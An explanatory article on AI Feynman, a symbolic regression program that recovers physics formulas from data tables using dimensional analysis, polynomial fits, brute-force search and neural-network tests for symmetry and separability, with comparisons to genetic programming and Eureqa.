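# AI Feynman: recovering physics equations from data with symmetry and separability tests

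## The problem of finding a formula from a table of numbers

AI Feynman is a computer program that takes a table of numbers and looks for the formula that produced it. Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and tested it on 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. The task, called symbolic regression, is older than computers. Udrescu and Tegmark (2020) give the example of Johannes Kepler, who got access to the best tables of planetary orbits in 1601. After four years and about 40 failed attempts with egg-shaped curves, he found that Mars moves on an ellipse.

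In an example of the task, each row of a small table gives a moving body's mass m, speed v and kinetic energy K.

| m (kg) | v (m/s) | K (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 24 |

Suppose each row of a table lists a mass m, a speed v and a kinetic energy K, related by the formula K = mv²/2. Symbolic regression means finding such a formula from the rows alone, including both its structure (m times the square of v) and its constants (the ½). In general, the table has n input columns x₁, …, xₙ and one output column y = f(x₁, …, xₙ), where the unknown f is called the target function. Real measurements add noise to the output.

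Linear regression starts from a form chosen in advance, here K = a + bm + cv, and solves a set of linear equations for a, b and c. No values of a, b and c fit this table, because in the linear form an extra kilogram always adds b joules, while in the table it adds 2 joules at the lower speed and 8 at the higher one. If we include mv² as a term, linear regression finds its coefficient, ½. Udrescu and Tegmark point out that symbolic regression reduces to linear equations whenever the target function is a weighted sum of functions known in advance. The problem is hard when those functions are unknown.

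Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, define the problem formally. They start with a set of building blocks: operations such as + and ×, functions such as sine, some constants, and the input variables. The search space F contains every function that can be built by combining these blocks. The task is to find the f in F with the smallest error L(y, f(x)) over the rows of the table, where L might be the mean squared error.

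A formula can fit a table of numbers closely without being the law that produced them. Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, point out that a polynomial of order 1,000 can pass exactly through any 1,000 distinct data points. Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, therefore define the goal as a fit that is simple as well as accurate.

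Early programs approached the problem with rules of thumb. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes BACON, a system by Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and two colleagues that looked for constant ratios, products and differences among measured quantities. On the table above, such a search would show that K/m is 2, 2, 8 and 8, so it depends only on the speed, and then that K/(mv²) is ½ in every row. AI Feynman similarly tests the data for regularities that remove a variable. Most programs developed between BACON and AI Feynman searched the space of formulas directly.

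### Formulas as trees and strings

To search through formulas, a program needs a uniform way of writing them. The usual one is a tree. Operations sit at the branching points, and variables and constants sit at the ends:

```
        ÷
       / \
      ×   2
     / \
    m   ×
       / \
      v   v
```

AI Feynman writes the same tree as a string in reverse Polish notation, which puts each operation after the things it acts on and so needs no parentheses. It has no symbol for 2, so it writes `1>`, where `>` adds one. Kinetic energy becomes the eight-symbol string `mvv**1>/`. Reading from the left, the computer stores m, v and v, multiplies the last two to get v², multiplies again to get mv², turns the 1 into a 2, and divides. The momentum of a fast particle in relativity, mv/√(1 − v²/c²), takes fourteen symbols and becomes `mv*1vv*cc*/-R/`, where `R` stands for the square root.

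### How fast the search space grows

Testing all strings in order of length must eventually reach the right one, but the number of strings grows exponentially with length. An alphabet of s symbols gives sⁿ strings of length n, so 15 symbols and length 10 give 15¹⁰, about 5.8 × 10¹¹. A computer that tested a million strings a second would take about a week to test them all. At length 14, enough for relativistic momentum, it would take about 900 years, and at length 21 about 160 billion years, more than ten times the age of the universe.

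Many of these strings are meaningless, like `+xy`, where the plus sign comes before the variables it should add. Others are duplicates, like `xy+` and `yx+`. Skipping them helps, but the count still grows exponentially. A smaller alphabet isn't an easy solution because it can make formulas longer. Without a symbol for π, for example, AI Feynman can still write it as twice the arcsine of 1, but this takes five symbols instead of one.

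Exhaustive search works on small formulas. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) describes a program that generates every tree up to a given number of nodes, using one input variable, free constants and six operations. Generating the trees of up to ten nodes and removing duplicates took 46 minutes on 196 processor cores, or about 150 core-hours, not counting the time to fit them to data. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (2025) adds that the fitting is easy to split among processors because each function can be fitted independently, whereas removing duplicates requires comparing functions with one another.

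There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that a fast method exists for every table. Udrescu and Tegmark called symbolic regression "likely" to be NP-hard, and Virgolin and Pissis proved it two years later. A fast method for every instance of an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for many other problems for which nobody has found one. The proof considers a table with a single row, whose inputs and output are whole numbers, and allows addition as the only operation. A formula with zero error then exists exactly when some of the inputs, repeats allowed, add up to the output. With inputs 6, 9 and 20, there is a formula for output 44 (6 + 9 + 9 + 20) but none for 43. Deciding this for arbitrary numbers is the unbounded subset sum problem, which computer scientists already knew to be NP-hard.

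However, the theorem only describes the worst case. The formulas that scientists want to find may be easier, and AI Feynman relies on this.

### Genetic programming and Eureqa

Before 2020, most work on symbolic regression used genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza popularized around 1990. The method starts with a population of random expression trees and scores each one by how well it fits the data. It then makes new trees by changing a node at random (mutation) or swapping branches between two parents (crossover), discards those that fit poorly, and repeats. *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search* (2021) notes that genetic programming searches only part of a fairly complete space of formulas, whereas enumeration searches all of a more limited space.

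Schmidt and Lipson, then at Cornell University, used the method to find physical laws in motion-tracking data. They allowed formulas of up to 128 operations, which gives roughly 10¹⁰⁸ possible equations, not counting different values of the constants. Their supplement traces one line of descent in a search for the equation of an ellipse. The score measures how well a candidate predicts the way x and y change together, and zero is perfect. The first formula, x + x − c − y, is random and scores −1.42. Nine changes later, the formula is (x + y − c)·y + c′x², which scores −0.30. A crossover then replaces the constant c with sin(x), which improves the score to −0.07 because sin(x) is close to x when x is small. The next mutation turns sin(x) into x, and the two x's cancel, leaving y² + c′x², in which only the constant still needs tuning.

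This research became Eureqa, a commercial program and AI Feynman's main rival in 2020. Its maker, Nutonian, was a separate company until DataRobot bought it in 2017, according to La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues (2021), in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*. They trace its method to several published refinements of genetic programming:

- Eureqa's formulas are graphs in which several terms can share one sub-expression, which saves memory.
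- New random formulas enter in every generation, and the selection rule counts youth as a merit, so that older and fitter formulas do not eliminate them at once.
- A second population evolves alongside the first. Its members are small samples of data rows, selected for how well they tell good formulas from bad, and scoring on a sample is much cheaper than scoring on the whole table.

Since the code is closed, La Cava and colleagues cannot confirm that the product still works this way. They also object to Udrescu and Tegmark's claim that Eureqa was the best existing method "by far", because Schmidt and Lipson never claimed this and the work behind Eureqa did not test it. So outperforming Eureqa, which solved about 70 of the 100 Feynman equations, means outperforming one strong program and is weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

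Schmidt and Lipson report that even with guided search, the time to find a law grows exponentially with the law's complexity in the worst case. On 32 cores, their runs took from a few minutes for a simple oscillator to 30 hours for a double pendulum.

Udrescu and Tegmark's main objection to genetic programming is that it rewards accuracy, and a more accurate formula need not be any closer, symbol by symbol, to the correct one. If the population settles on a formula that fits well but has the wrong form, every small change makes the fit worse and the search can get stuck. They add that the parts of a correct formula may be useless on their own. When the answer is a ratio, neither the numerator nor the denominator need fit the data by itself, so the search can discard both before combining them.

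A formula with the wrong form can closely match the right one over a limited range. For a swinging pendulum with angle θ and angular velocity ω, the quantity ω² − 19.6 cos θ stays constant. When Schmidt and Lipson removed sine and cosine from their program's building blocks, it returned ω² + 9.7108θ² − 0.7042θ⁴ instead. From θ = 0 to θ = 1 radian, the part that depends on the angle rises by 9.007 in this formula and by 9.010 in the true law. From 0 to 3 radians, it rises by 30.4 and 39.0 respectively. Data from modest swings would hardly distinguish the two formulas, even though they have little in common as strings of symbols.

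That search had no cosine to find, so it is not quite the trap that Udrescu and Tegmark describe. The double pendulum is a closer example. With the full set of blocks but only data from fast chaotic motion, the search settled on conservation of angular momentum, which is roughly true when gravity hardly matters. It found the exact energy law after Schmidt and Lipson added data from slow swings. Wider data can sometimes free a stuck search, and Eureqa keeps adding new formulas for the same purpose. A search can still get stuck, but nobody can say in advance how often this will matter.

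### Making the problem smaller

AI Feynman tries to shrink the problem before searching. Suppose the formula is a product of two factors, each ten symbols long and with no variables in common. Written as one string, it has 21 symbols, and there are about 5 × 10²⁴ strings of that length. If the program could separate the factors first, it would have to search only 5.8 × 10¹¹ strings for each. At a million strings a second, the two searches would take about two weeks, while a search for the whole formula would take 160 billion years.

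The program therefore needs to detect that the target function splits before it has the formula. Udrescu and Tegmark do this with a neural network, a function with many thousands of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers little by little until the network's outputs match the output column of the table. The trained network is too complicated for anyone to read as a law, but it estimates the target function at any point within the range of the data, including points missing from the table. A network used this way is called a surrogate network. It makes numerical experiments possible, such as shifting two inputs by the same amount and checking whether the output changes.

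A trained network also supplies gradients. A function's gradient is the list of its rates of change, one for each input. For the kinetic energy K = mv²/2, the gradient is (v²/2, mv), so at m = 2 kg and v = 2 m/s the energy rises by 2 joules per extra kilogram and by 4 joules per extra metre per second. The second version of AI Feynman relies heavily on gradients.

Such experiments work only if the target function has structure to find, and a function picked at random from the search space usually has none. Udrescu and Tegmark list six properties that formulas in physics often have, each of which makes a method possible.

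| Property | What it means | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Units | The output and the inputs have known physical units | Dimensional analysis, which often leaves fewer variables, all without units |
| Low-order polynomial | The formula, or a part of it, is a polynomial of low degree, like x² + y² + z² | A direct solution for the coefficients by linear equations |
| Compositionality | The formula combines a few elementary functions, each usually of one or two arguments | A small tree, which brute-force search may reach |
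| Smoothness | The function is continuous, perhaps even analytic (equal to its own power series near each point) | A close approximation by a neural network |
| Symmetry | The output stays the same when certain inputs shift, rotate or change scale together | A new problem with at least one variable fewer |
| Separability | The function is a sum or product of two parts with no variables in common | Two smaller problems in place of one |

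Udrescu and Tegmark acknowledge that it is an open question why physics formulas have these properties. The program relies on the properties without needing to explain them, and it did worse on a collection of more arbitrary formulas with less of this structure than it did on physics formulas.

The program first uses dimensional analysis to replace the inputs, where possible, with fewer variables that have no units. It then tries a polynomial fit, followed by a time-limited brute-force search, and repeats both after applying a simple function, such as a square or a logarithm, to the output column. If nothing works, it trains a surrogate network and tests whether two inputs matter only through their difference, sum, product or ratio, and whether the function separates into two parts. It also tries setting two inputs equal. Each success produces one or two new tables, usually with fewer columns.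 The program repeats the whole procedure on each table and then combines the solutions. Udrescu and Tegmark posted the preprint in May 2019, and *Science Advances* published the paper on 15 April 2020. In June 2020 they and four colleagues posted a second version, AI Feynman 2.0, which uses gradients to find more general kinds of structure and keeps a range of candidate formulas, from simple to accurate, to cope better with noise.

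## First steps: units, polynomial fits and brute-force search

The first version of AI Feynman tries dimensional analysis, polynomial fits and brute-force search before it trains a neural network.

### Dimensional analysis

The two sides of a physical equation must have the same units. An energy can equal a mass times a squared speed, but not a mass times a speed. So the user supplies a table of units along with the data. The table describes each variable by five integers, which are the powers of the metre, second, kilogram, kelvin and volt in its units. A speed, in metres per second, is (1, −1, 0, 0, 0).

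Suppose the data give the stiffness k of a spring, the distance x by which it is stretched, and the stored energy U. The true formula is U = kx²/2, but the program has only the numbers and these units:

| | k | x | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| metre | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| second | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| kilogram | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| kelvin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| volt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program looks for powers p₁ and p₂ that give k^p₁ · x^p₂ the units of energy. Multiplying two quantities adds their unit vectors, so each row of the table is a linear equation. The metre row gives p₂ = 2, the second row gives −2p₁ = −2, and the kilogram row gives p₁ = 1. With the input columns as a matrix M and the output column as a vector b, the equations are Mp = b. The only solution is p = (1, 2), so kx² has the units of energy and U/(kx²) has no units.

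Next, the program looks for combinations of the inputs that have no units. Their exponents are the solutions of Mu = 0, the null space of M. Here the only solution is zero, because a product of powers of a stiffness and a length has units unless both powers are zero. With no unitless combination to depend on, U/(kx²) must be constant. Its value has to come from the data, and one row is enough. If k = 3 N/m, x = 2 m and U = 6 joules, the constant is 6/12 = ½. Udrescu and Tegmark report that the program solved this problem in nine seconds.

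The relativistic formula for the mass of a moving body, m = m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), takes as inputs the rest mass m₀, with units (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), and the speeds v and c, both with units (1, −1, 0, 0, 0). Raising m₀, v and c to the powers (1, 0, 0) gives the units of mass, so the new output is m/m₀. The null space consists of the multiples of (0, 1, −1), which corresponds to v/c. This reduces the three input columns to one, a = v/c, and the program now has to find m/m₀ = 1/√(1 − a²).

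This automates a textbook result, the Buckingham Π theorem. Podina, Darooneh and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Symbolic Regression and Universal Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Dimensional Analysis*, state that n variables and k basic units leave n − k unitless quantities. The null space gives the right number for relativistic mass, but this formula would give 4 − 3 = 1, which is one too few, because metres and seconds appear only as metres per second.

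The new variables are not unique. The quantity m₀v/c also has the units of mass, and dividing by it would leave the longer formula 1/(a√(1 − a²)). The program chooses the new variables so that as many powers as possible are zero, which makes each new variable depend on few old ones. According to Udrescu and Tegmark, the remaining powers are then usually whole numbers, which makes the final formula much easier to find. If a were √(v/c) instead of v/c, for example, the formula would contain a⁴ instead of a².

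Even this rule leaves some choices open. For the gravitational energy U = Gm₁m₂(1/r₂ − 1/r₁), Podina and colleagues divide U by Gm₁²/r₂ and use the ratios s = m₂/m₁ and t = r₁/r₂, which leaves s(t − 1)/t. If t were r₂/r₁ instead, the formula would be the polynomial s(1 − t). Both choices have the same number of zeros, but the second gives an easier problem.

A mistake in the unit table can make a problem unsolvable. If someone enters x in seconds for the spring, the mistake is obvious because no combination of k and x contains metres, so Mp = b has no solution. Other mistakes are harder to notice. The formula for the drift velocity of a charged particle is v = μqV/d, where q is the charge, V the voltage and d a distance. The units of μ must therefore be seconds per kilogram, but Udrescu and Tegmark print them as kilograms per second. With the printed units, Mp = b has exactly one solution,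 qV/(μd), and there are no unitless variables. The program would therefore treat vμd/(qV) as a constant, but it equals μ², which goes from 1 to 25 as μ goes from 1 to 5. Since AI Feynman solved this problem by dimensional analysis alone, the mistake is probably only in the printed table.

Leaving out a physical constant causes a similar problem. Without a column for the speed of light, the units would imply that m/m₀ is constant. The Feynman database avoids this by including constants such as c and G as input columns.

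Dimensional analysis alone solved about a quarter of the 100 Feynman equations. When Udrescu and Tegmark switched it off, the program still solved 93, because its neural-network tests can remove many of the same variables, though more slowly.

The gain can be larger for a program without such tests. Podina and colleagues tried PySR, an open-source genetic programming system, on seven formulas with ten noiseless rows each. It recovered only Newton's law of gravitation from the original columns. Dimensional analysis reduced Coulomb's law to a constant that needed no search, and PySR then recovered five of the other six formulas. With 100 rows, it recovered all six. Part of the improvement may come from using unitless ratios, which avoid extreme values such as masses of 10⁻²³ kg.

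### Polynomial fits

The program then tests whether the output is a polynomial in the remaining inputs, trying degrees 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. With two inputs a and b, a polynomial of degree 2 has six coefficients:

y = c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃a² + c₄ab + c₅b²

Each row of data gives values for y, a and b, and so one linear equation in the six coefficients. There are usually far more rows than coefficients, and noise may prevent any choice of coefficients from satisfying every equation. The least-squares fit comes from solving AᵀAc = Aᵀy for the coefficients c, where each row of the matrix A lists 1, a, b, a², ab and b² for one row of data. The program accepts the polynomial if its root-mean-square error is at most 10⁻⁴.

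For example, the kinetic energy of a body moving in three dimensions is K = m(vₓ² + v_y² + v_z²)/2. This is a polynomial of degree 3 in four variables, with 35 possible coefficients. Dividing by mvₓ² and setting a = v_y/vₓ and b = v_z/vₓ leaves (1 + a² + b²)/2. The fit then gives ½ for c₀, c₃ and c₅ and zero for the other three coefficients. (Udrescu and Tegmark credit brute-force search with solving this problem, so the program may not always have tried polynomials first.)

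Polynomial fitting is fast even with many inputs. A degree-4 polynomial has 15 coefficients for two inputs and 715 for nine, and a computer can solve 715 linear equations quickly. The fixed threshold works poorly on noisy data, because 1% noise in an output near 1 gives even the correct polynomial an error of about 0.01. Udrescu and Tegmark therefore adjusted the thresholds in their noise tests, and the second version instead compares candidates by simplicity and accuracy.

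### Brute-force search

If no polynomial fits, the program tries strings of symbols in order of length. Here are the steps in evaluating the string for relativistic momentum, `mv*1vv*cc*/-R/`, with m = 2, v = 3 and c = 5:

| Symbols read | Numbers in storage afterwards |
|---|---|
| `mv*` | 6 |
| `1` | 6, 1 |
| `vv*` | 6, 1, 9 |
| `cc*` | 6, 1, 9, 25 |
| `/` | 6, 1, 0.36 |
| `-` | 6, 0.64 |
| `R` | 6, 0.8 |
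| `/` | 7.5 |

A string is valid if there are always enough numbers in storage for the next operation and exactly one number is left at the end. The program generates only valid strings. With one input variable and the 14 symbols the program tries first, there are 171 million strings of length seven, but only 3.0 million are valid.

It is hard to know in advance which symbols a formula will need, so the program tries three sets in turn, adding the input variables to each:

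| Set | Contents |
|---|---|
| `+-*/><~SPLICER` (14 symbols) | The four arithmetic operations, adding one, subtracting one, changing sign, sine, π, natural logarithm, inverse, cosine, exponential and square root |
| `+-*/>0~` (7 symbols) | The four arithmetic operations, adding one, zero and changing sign |
| `+-*/><~REPLICANTS0` (18 symbols) | Everything in the 14-symbol set, plus absolute value, arcsine, arctangent and zero |

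A larger symbol set makes the search slower at every length. With one input variable, the 14-symbol set gives 5.8 billion valid strings of length ten, while the 7-symbol set gives 6.6 million. A search with the smaller set can therefore reach longer formulas in the same time, but only those that use nothing beyond arithmetic.

A missing symbol can also make a formula longer. No set has a symbol for powers, so the program writes a^b as `aLb*E`, the exponential of b times the logarithm of a. This takes five symbols, while a power symbol would reduce it to three. The factor 4π takes seven symbols, `PPPP+++`. Two of the Feynman equations needed the 7-symbol set and two needed the 18-symbol set. The published solution times leave out the time spent on the sets that failed, which was one hour for the first pair and two hours for the second.

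Dimensional analysis also greatly shortens the brute-force search. After it, relativistic mass needs only the seven-symbol string `aa*~>RI`, which means square a, change the sign, add one, take the square root and invert. At a million strings a second, testing all valid strings of this length takes three seconds. The original formula has three variables and needs 12 symbols, as in `mvv*cc*/~>R/`. Testing the approximately 7.4 trillion valid strings of that length would take almost three months. The program solved the problem in 14 seconds.

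The brute-force search can reject most wrong formulas with little testing. Udrescu and colleagues explain that the first version of AI Feynman rejects a formula as soon as its error on a single row of data exceeds a threshold. One bad measurement can therefore eliminate the correct formula, so the second version uses a statistical test instead.

Many formulas include a constant factor or an added constant, and searching for these symbol by symbol would take a lot of computation. One variant of the search therefore solves for a constant factor C and another for an added constant C, so that each only has to find the rest of the formula, g(x). If y = C·g(x), then y/g(x) equals C in every row of the data, and if y = g(x) + C, then y − g(x) equals C in every row.

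The variable part of the standard normal distribution, e^(−x²/2)/√(2π), can be written in six symbols as `xx*ERI`, and there are about 246,000 valid strings of that length. Including the constant takes ten symbols, `xx*EPP+*RI`, which means searching among billions of strings. AI Feynman solved this problem in 16 seconds and needed only ten rows of data, whereas Eureqa failed.

Other programs have also had trouble with this formula. *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* compares an exhaustive search with five other programs on 100,000 rows of noiseless data. The exhaustive search found A·B^(x²), with A = 0.3989 and B = 0.6065, which are close to 1/√(2π) and 1/√e. Of the other five, only Operon, a genetic programming system, found the normal distribution, but in a needlessly complicated form. The other four, including PySR, failed.

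That exhaustive search fits constants anywhere in a formula, whereas AI Feynman solves only for a constant that multiplies the whole formula or is added to it. Fitting constants anywhere takes a lot of computation. A full run up to ten nodes, including the fitting, takes about 200 processor-hours, and even a much larger computer could add only about one node. Udrescu and Tegmark suggest adding fitted constants, which Eureqa already had, to AI Feynman if this does not slow the search too much.

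### Choosing among strings that fit

Several strings may fit the data well, and the most accurate is not always the correct one. Udrescu and Tegmark adapt a rule from *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning* (Wu and Tegmark, 2018) that scores a theory by its description length, the total number of bits needed to write down the theory and its prediction errors. Halving one error saves about one bit.

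AI Feynman's first version considers only strings with a root-mean-square error ε below 10⁻⁵, or below ten times the network's validation error if a neural network generated the table. Among these, it chooses the one with the smallest value of

DL = log₂ N + λ log₂[max(1, ε/10⁻¹⁵)]

Here N is the string's position in the list of strings tried. Identifying one item in a list of N takes about log₂ N bits, so long strings take more bits. The second term measures the error, counting anything below 10⁻¹⁵ as zero. Setting λ to the number of data rows would make this term roughly the number of bits needed to store every error. Udrescu and Tegmark use the square root of the number of rows instead, to favour simpler formulas.

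For example, suppose the data on relativistic mass cover only speeds up to 5% of the speed of light. In this range, 1/cos a differs from the correct formula, 1/√(1 − a²), by only about a⁴/6. The table compares the two formulas on clean data and on data with noise of 10⁻⁶. The positions are approximate, but the result does not depend on their exact values.

| | 1/cos a | 1/√(1 − a²) |
|---|---|---|
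| String | `aCI` | `aa*~>RI` |
| Position N | about 100 | about 2 million |
| log₂ N | 6.6 | 20.9 |
| Error on clean data | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| DL, 100 clean rows (λ = 10) | 290 | **21** |
| Error on noisy data | 1.06 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
| DL, 100 noisy rows (λ = 10) | **306** | 320 |
| DL, 100,000 noisy rows (λ = 316) | 9,487 | **9,475** |

With clean data, the rule easily picks the correct formula. With 100 noisy rows, it picks the wrong one, because the correct formula's slightly better accuracy saves less than one bit while its longer string adds 14. The rule picks the correct formula again once there are more than about 30,000 rows. If λ were the number of rows itself, about 170 would be enough. The preference for simple formulas therefore protects against overfitting, but it can also make the program need much more data to distinguish a true law from a simpler approximation.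 Data from a wider range of speeds would help too, since the two formulas differ by more than 1% at half the speed of light.

The rule can work only if the search continues after finding an acceptable string, but Udrescu and Tegmark also write that the search ends when the largest error falls below a threshold. If it ended at the first such string, it would return 1/cos a in this example even with clean data, because its largest error is only about 10⁻⁶.

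### Transforming the output and the inputs

Sometimes a formula is hard to find only because of its outermost function. The program therefore repeats the polynomial fit and the brute-force search after applying a function to the output column. It tries the square, square root, logarithm, exponential, inverse, sine, cosine, tangent, arcsine, arccosine and arctangent. If an attempt succeeds, undoing the function gives a formula for the original output.

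The distance between two points in space is

d = √[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² + (z₁ − z₂)²]

The square of the distance d between two points in three dimensions is a polynomial. Multiplied out, d² has six squares with coefficient 1 and three products, such as x₁x₂, with coefficient −2. A polynomial of degree 2 in six variables has 28 coefficients, so a correct fit has these nine and sets the other 19 to zero. The program solved the two-dimensional version in the Feynman database this way in about nine minutes, after dimensional analysis had reduced its four inputs to three.

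Other transformations work the same way. Inverting the output turns one part of Newton's law of gravitation into a polynomial. Taking the sine of the output turns the law of refraction, θ₁ = arcsin(n sin θ₂), into n sin θ₂, so the program no longer needs a symbol for arcsine. Taking the logarithm can also turn a constant inside an exponential, which brute-force search can't solve for directly, into a constant factor. For example, y = e^(−2.7x) becomes ln y = −2.7x.

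The program applies the same functions to the inputs, one at a time, and also tries doubling and halving them. Doubling an input can make a formula much shorter. For example, none of the symbol sets contains the hyperbolic tangent, which appears in a formula for the magnetization of a material, but tanh x equals (e^(2x) − 1)/(e^(2x) + 1). This takes 11 symbols in terms of x, `xx+E<xx+E>/`, and seven in terms of z = 2x, `zE<zE>/`.

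A transformation can also make a bad fit look good. The arctangent of any number above 10,000 is within 10⁻⁴ of π/2, so if every output is that large, a constant passes the polynomial test after this transformation, even though the original values may differ greatly. Checking the formula against the original outputs would expose the mistake.

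## Testing a fitted neural network for symmetry and separability

When neither a polynomial nor a short string fits the table, AI Feynman trains its surrogate network and begins to test the target function.

### The surrogate network

The tests need a network because the data table almost never contains the points they require. To find out whether only the difference between x₁ and x₂ matters, for example, the program has to compare points where the two inputs differ by the same amount. If they differ by 1.61803 in one row, to use Udrescu and Tegmark's example, the table will typically have no other row with exactly that difference.

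Using the nearest row instead would be too crude. The tables in the Feynman database have 100,000 rows, with most inputs drawn at random between 1 and 5. For a function of six inputs, the rows are about as dense as a grid with seven values of each input, spaced 0.6 apart.

The surrogate network has six hidden layers, three with 128 neurons followed by three with 64. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies the softplus function, ln(1 + e^z), to the total z. Softplus is close to zero when z is very negative, close to z when z is large, and smooth in between. With two inputs, the network has about 50,000 adjustable weights and constants.

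The program trains the network on 80,000 of the rows and keeps the other 20,000 to check it. It goes through the training rows 100 times in batches of 2,048, adjusting the network after each batch, or about 4,000 times in all. The validation error is the root-mean-square error on the rows kept back. Udrescu and Tegmark got validation errors between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ of the output's root-mean-square size. If the output is typically around 10, the network is off by between 0.01 and 0.0001. The program uses the network only if the validation error is below 10⁻².

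More data should in principle make the network more accurate, because the noise in different rows averages out. An ideal network's error would be proportional to the noise divided by the square root of the number of rows. With 1% noise and 100,000 rows, this gives about 3 × 10⁻⁵, times a factor that depends on the function. Real networks are limited in size and imperfectly trained, so some error remains even with unlimited noiseless data. Udrescu and Tegmark describe this error as a kind of noise that the program adds to its own data, and they hope better networks will reduce it to about 10⁻⁶.

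### Testing for symmetry

One of the Feynman equations gives the distance between two points from their distances x₁ and x₂ to an origin and their angles θ₁ and θ₂:

x = √[x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂)]

Dimensional analysis turns this into y = √[1 + r² − 2r cos(θ₁ − θ₂)], where y = x/x₁ and r = x₂/x₁. Rotating both points about the origin adds the same angle to θ₁ and θ₂ and does not change the distance. For example, when r = 2, θ₁ = 1.5 and θ₂ = 0.5, y is 1.685. Adding 1 to both angles leaves y at 1.685, but adding 1 to r and θ₁ raises it to 3.535.

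For every pair of inputs, AI Feynman tests whether the network's output depends on them only through their difference. It adds 1 to both columns in every row and computes the root-mean-square change in the network's output. If the change is small enough, the program replaces the two columns with one column for x₁ − x₂. The output column keeps its original values, so the new table contains none of the network's error. The program then starts over with the smaller table.

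In the distance example, the new table has two inputs, r and d = θ₁ − θ₂. Squaring the output leaves 1 + r² − 2r cos d, which is the ten-symbol string `rdC-dC-r*>`. AI Feynman solved the problem in about 36 minutes, but Eureqa failed.

Three similar tests check whether the output depends on two inputs only through their sum, product or ratio. Each test changes both inputs while keeping that combination the same.

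| Combination | Change to the inputs | If the output never changes, then |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | Add a to both | a = −x₂ gives f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁ − x₂, 0) |
| Sum | Add a to x₁ and subtract it from x₂ | a = x₂ gives f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁ + x₂, 0) |
| Product | Multiply x₁ by a and divide x₂ by a | a = x₂ gives f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁x₂, 1) |
| Ratio | Multiply both by a | a = 1/x₂ gives f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁/x₂, 1) |

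The last column shows why the tests work. If the output stays the same for every a, we can choose the a that turns the second input into a fixed number. The right-hand side then depends on a single quantity, so the program can keep only that quantity without losing information.

A function depends on x₁ and x₂ only through x₁ − x₂ if adding any constant a to both leaves the output unchanged, but the published pseudocode tries only a = 1. The function sin(2πx₁) would pass this test with any variable x₂ that doesn't affect it, because it repeats whenever x₁ grows by 1, even though it is not a function of x₁ − x₂. Trying a second shift, such as a = 0.7, would reveal the error.

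The product test helped with a formula for a material's dielectric constant, 1 + nα/(1 − nα/3), in which n and α appear only as nα. The ratio test helped with the Klein–Nishina formula for light scattering off electrons, in which two frequencies appear only as their ratio. None of the solutions that Udrescu and Tegmark list used the sum test.

These four tests cannot find every symmetry. For example, an output that depends on x₁² + x₂² stays the same when the point (x₁, x₂) rotates around the origin, but none of the four changes in the table is a rotation. The second version of AI Feynman uses gradients to find combinations like x₁² + x₂².

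### Testing for separability

A function of two inputs is multiplicatively separable if f(x₁, x₂) = g(x₁)h(x₂) for some functions g and h. The program knows neither g nor h, but it can test for them by fixing each input in turn. It chooses a constant c₁ for the first input and c₂ for the second, and checks whether

f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c₂) · f(c₁, x₂) / f(c₁, c₂)

If f is a product, the right-hand side is g(x₁)h(c₂) · g(c₁)h(x₂) / [g(c₁)h(c₂)]. The factors g(c₁) and h(c₂) cancel, leaving g(x₁)h(x₂), which is f(x₁, x₂). Conversely, if the equation holds at every point, f is a product, because f(x₁, c₂) depends only on x₁, f(c₁, x₂) depends only on x₂, and f(c₁, c₂) is a constant.

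For a sum, f(x₁, x₂) = g(x₁) + h(x₂), the program replaces multiplication with addition and division with subtraction:

f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c₂) + f(c₁, x₂) − f(c₁, c₂)

The right-hand side is g(x₁) + h(c₂) + g(c₁) + h(x₂) − g(c₁) − h(c₂), and the constants cancel again.

Udrescu and Tegmark set c₁ and c₂ to the average values of the two inputs. For inputs between 1 and 5, both are about 3. Here are the two tests at the point (2, 4) for one function that is a product and one that is a sum:

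| | x₁x₂² | x₁ + x₂² |
|---|---|---|
| f(2, 3) | 18 | 11 |
| f(3, 4) | 48 | 19 |
| f(3, 3) | 27 | 12 |
| Product test | 18 × 48 / 27 = **32** | 11 × 19 / 12 = 17.4 |
| Sum test | 18 + 48 − 27 = 39 | 11 + 19 − 12 = **18** |
| True value f(2, 4) | 32 | 18 |

Each test gives the true value for its matching form, the product or the sum. The program repeats the calculation for every row, using the network to compute all the values, and accepts the separation if the root-mean-square difference is small enough.

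A product plus a constant, such as 5 + x₁x₂², fails both tests, so Udrescu and Tegmark also tested for the form a + g(x₁)h(x₂). They kept the simpler product test as a backup because it was more reliable when a was zero.

### More than two inputs

With more than two inputs, the program tests whether one group of inputs separates from the rest. It uses the same equations, except that x₁ and x₂ in the equations each stand for a group. For example, to test x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, where the variables are individual inputs, it can fix x₃ and x₄ while varying x₁ and x₂, then fix x₁ and x₂ while varying x₃ and x₄.

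There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide n inputs into two groups, so the number of separability tests roughly doubles with each extra input. The number of pairs to test for symmetry, n(n − 1)/2, grows much more slowly.

| Inputs | Pairs | Ways to divide into two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 15 | 31 |
| 9 | 36 | 255 |
| 20 | 190 | 524,287 |

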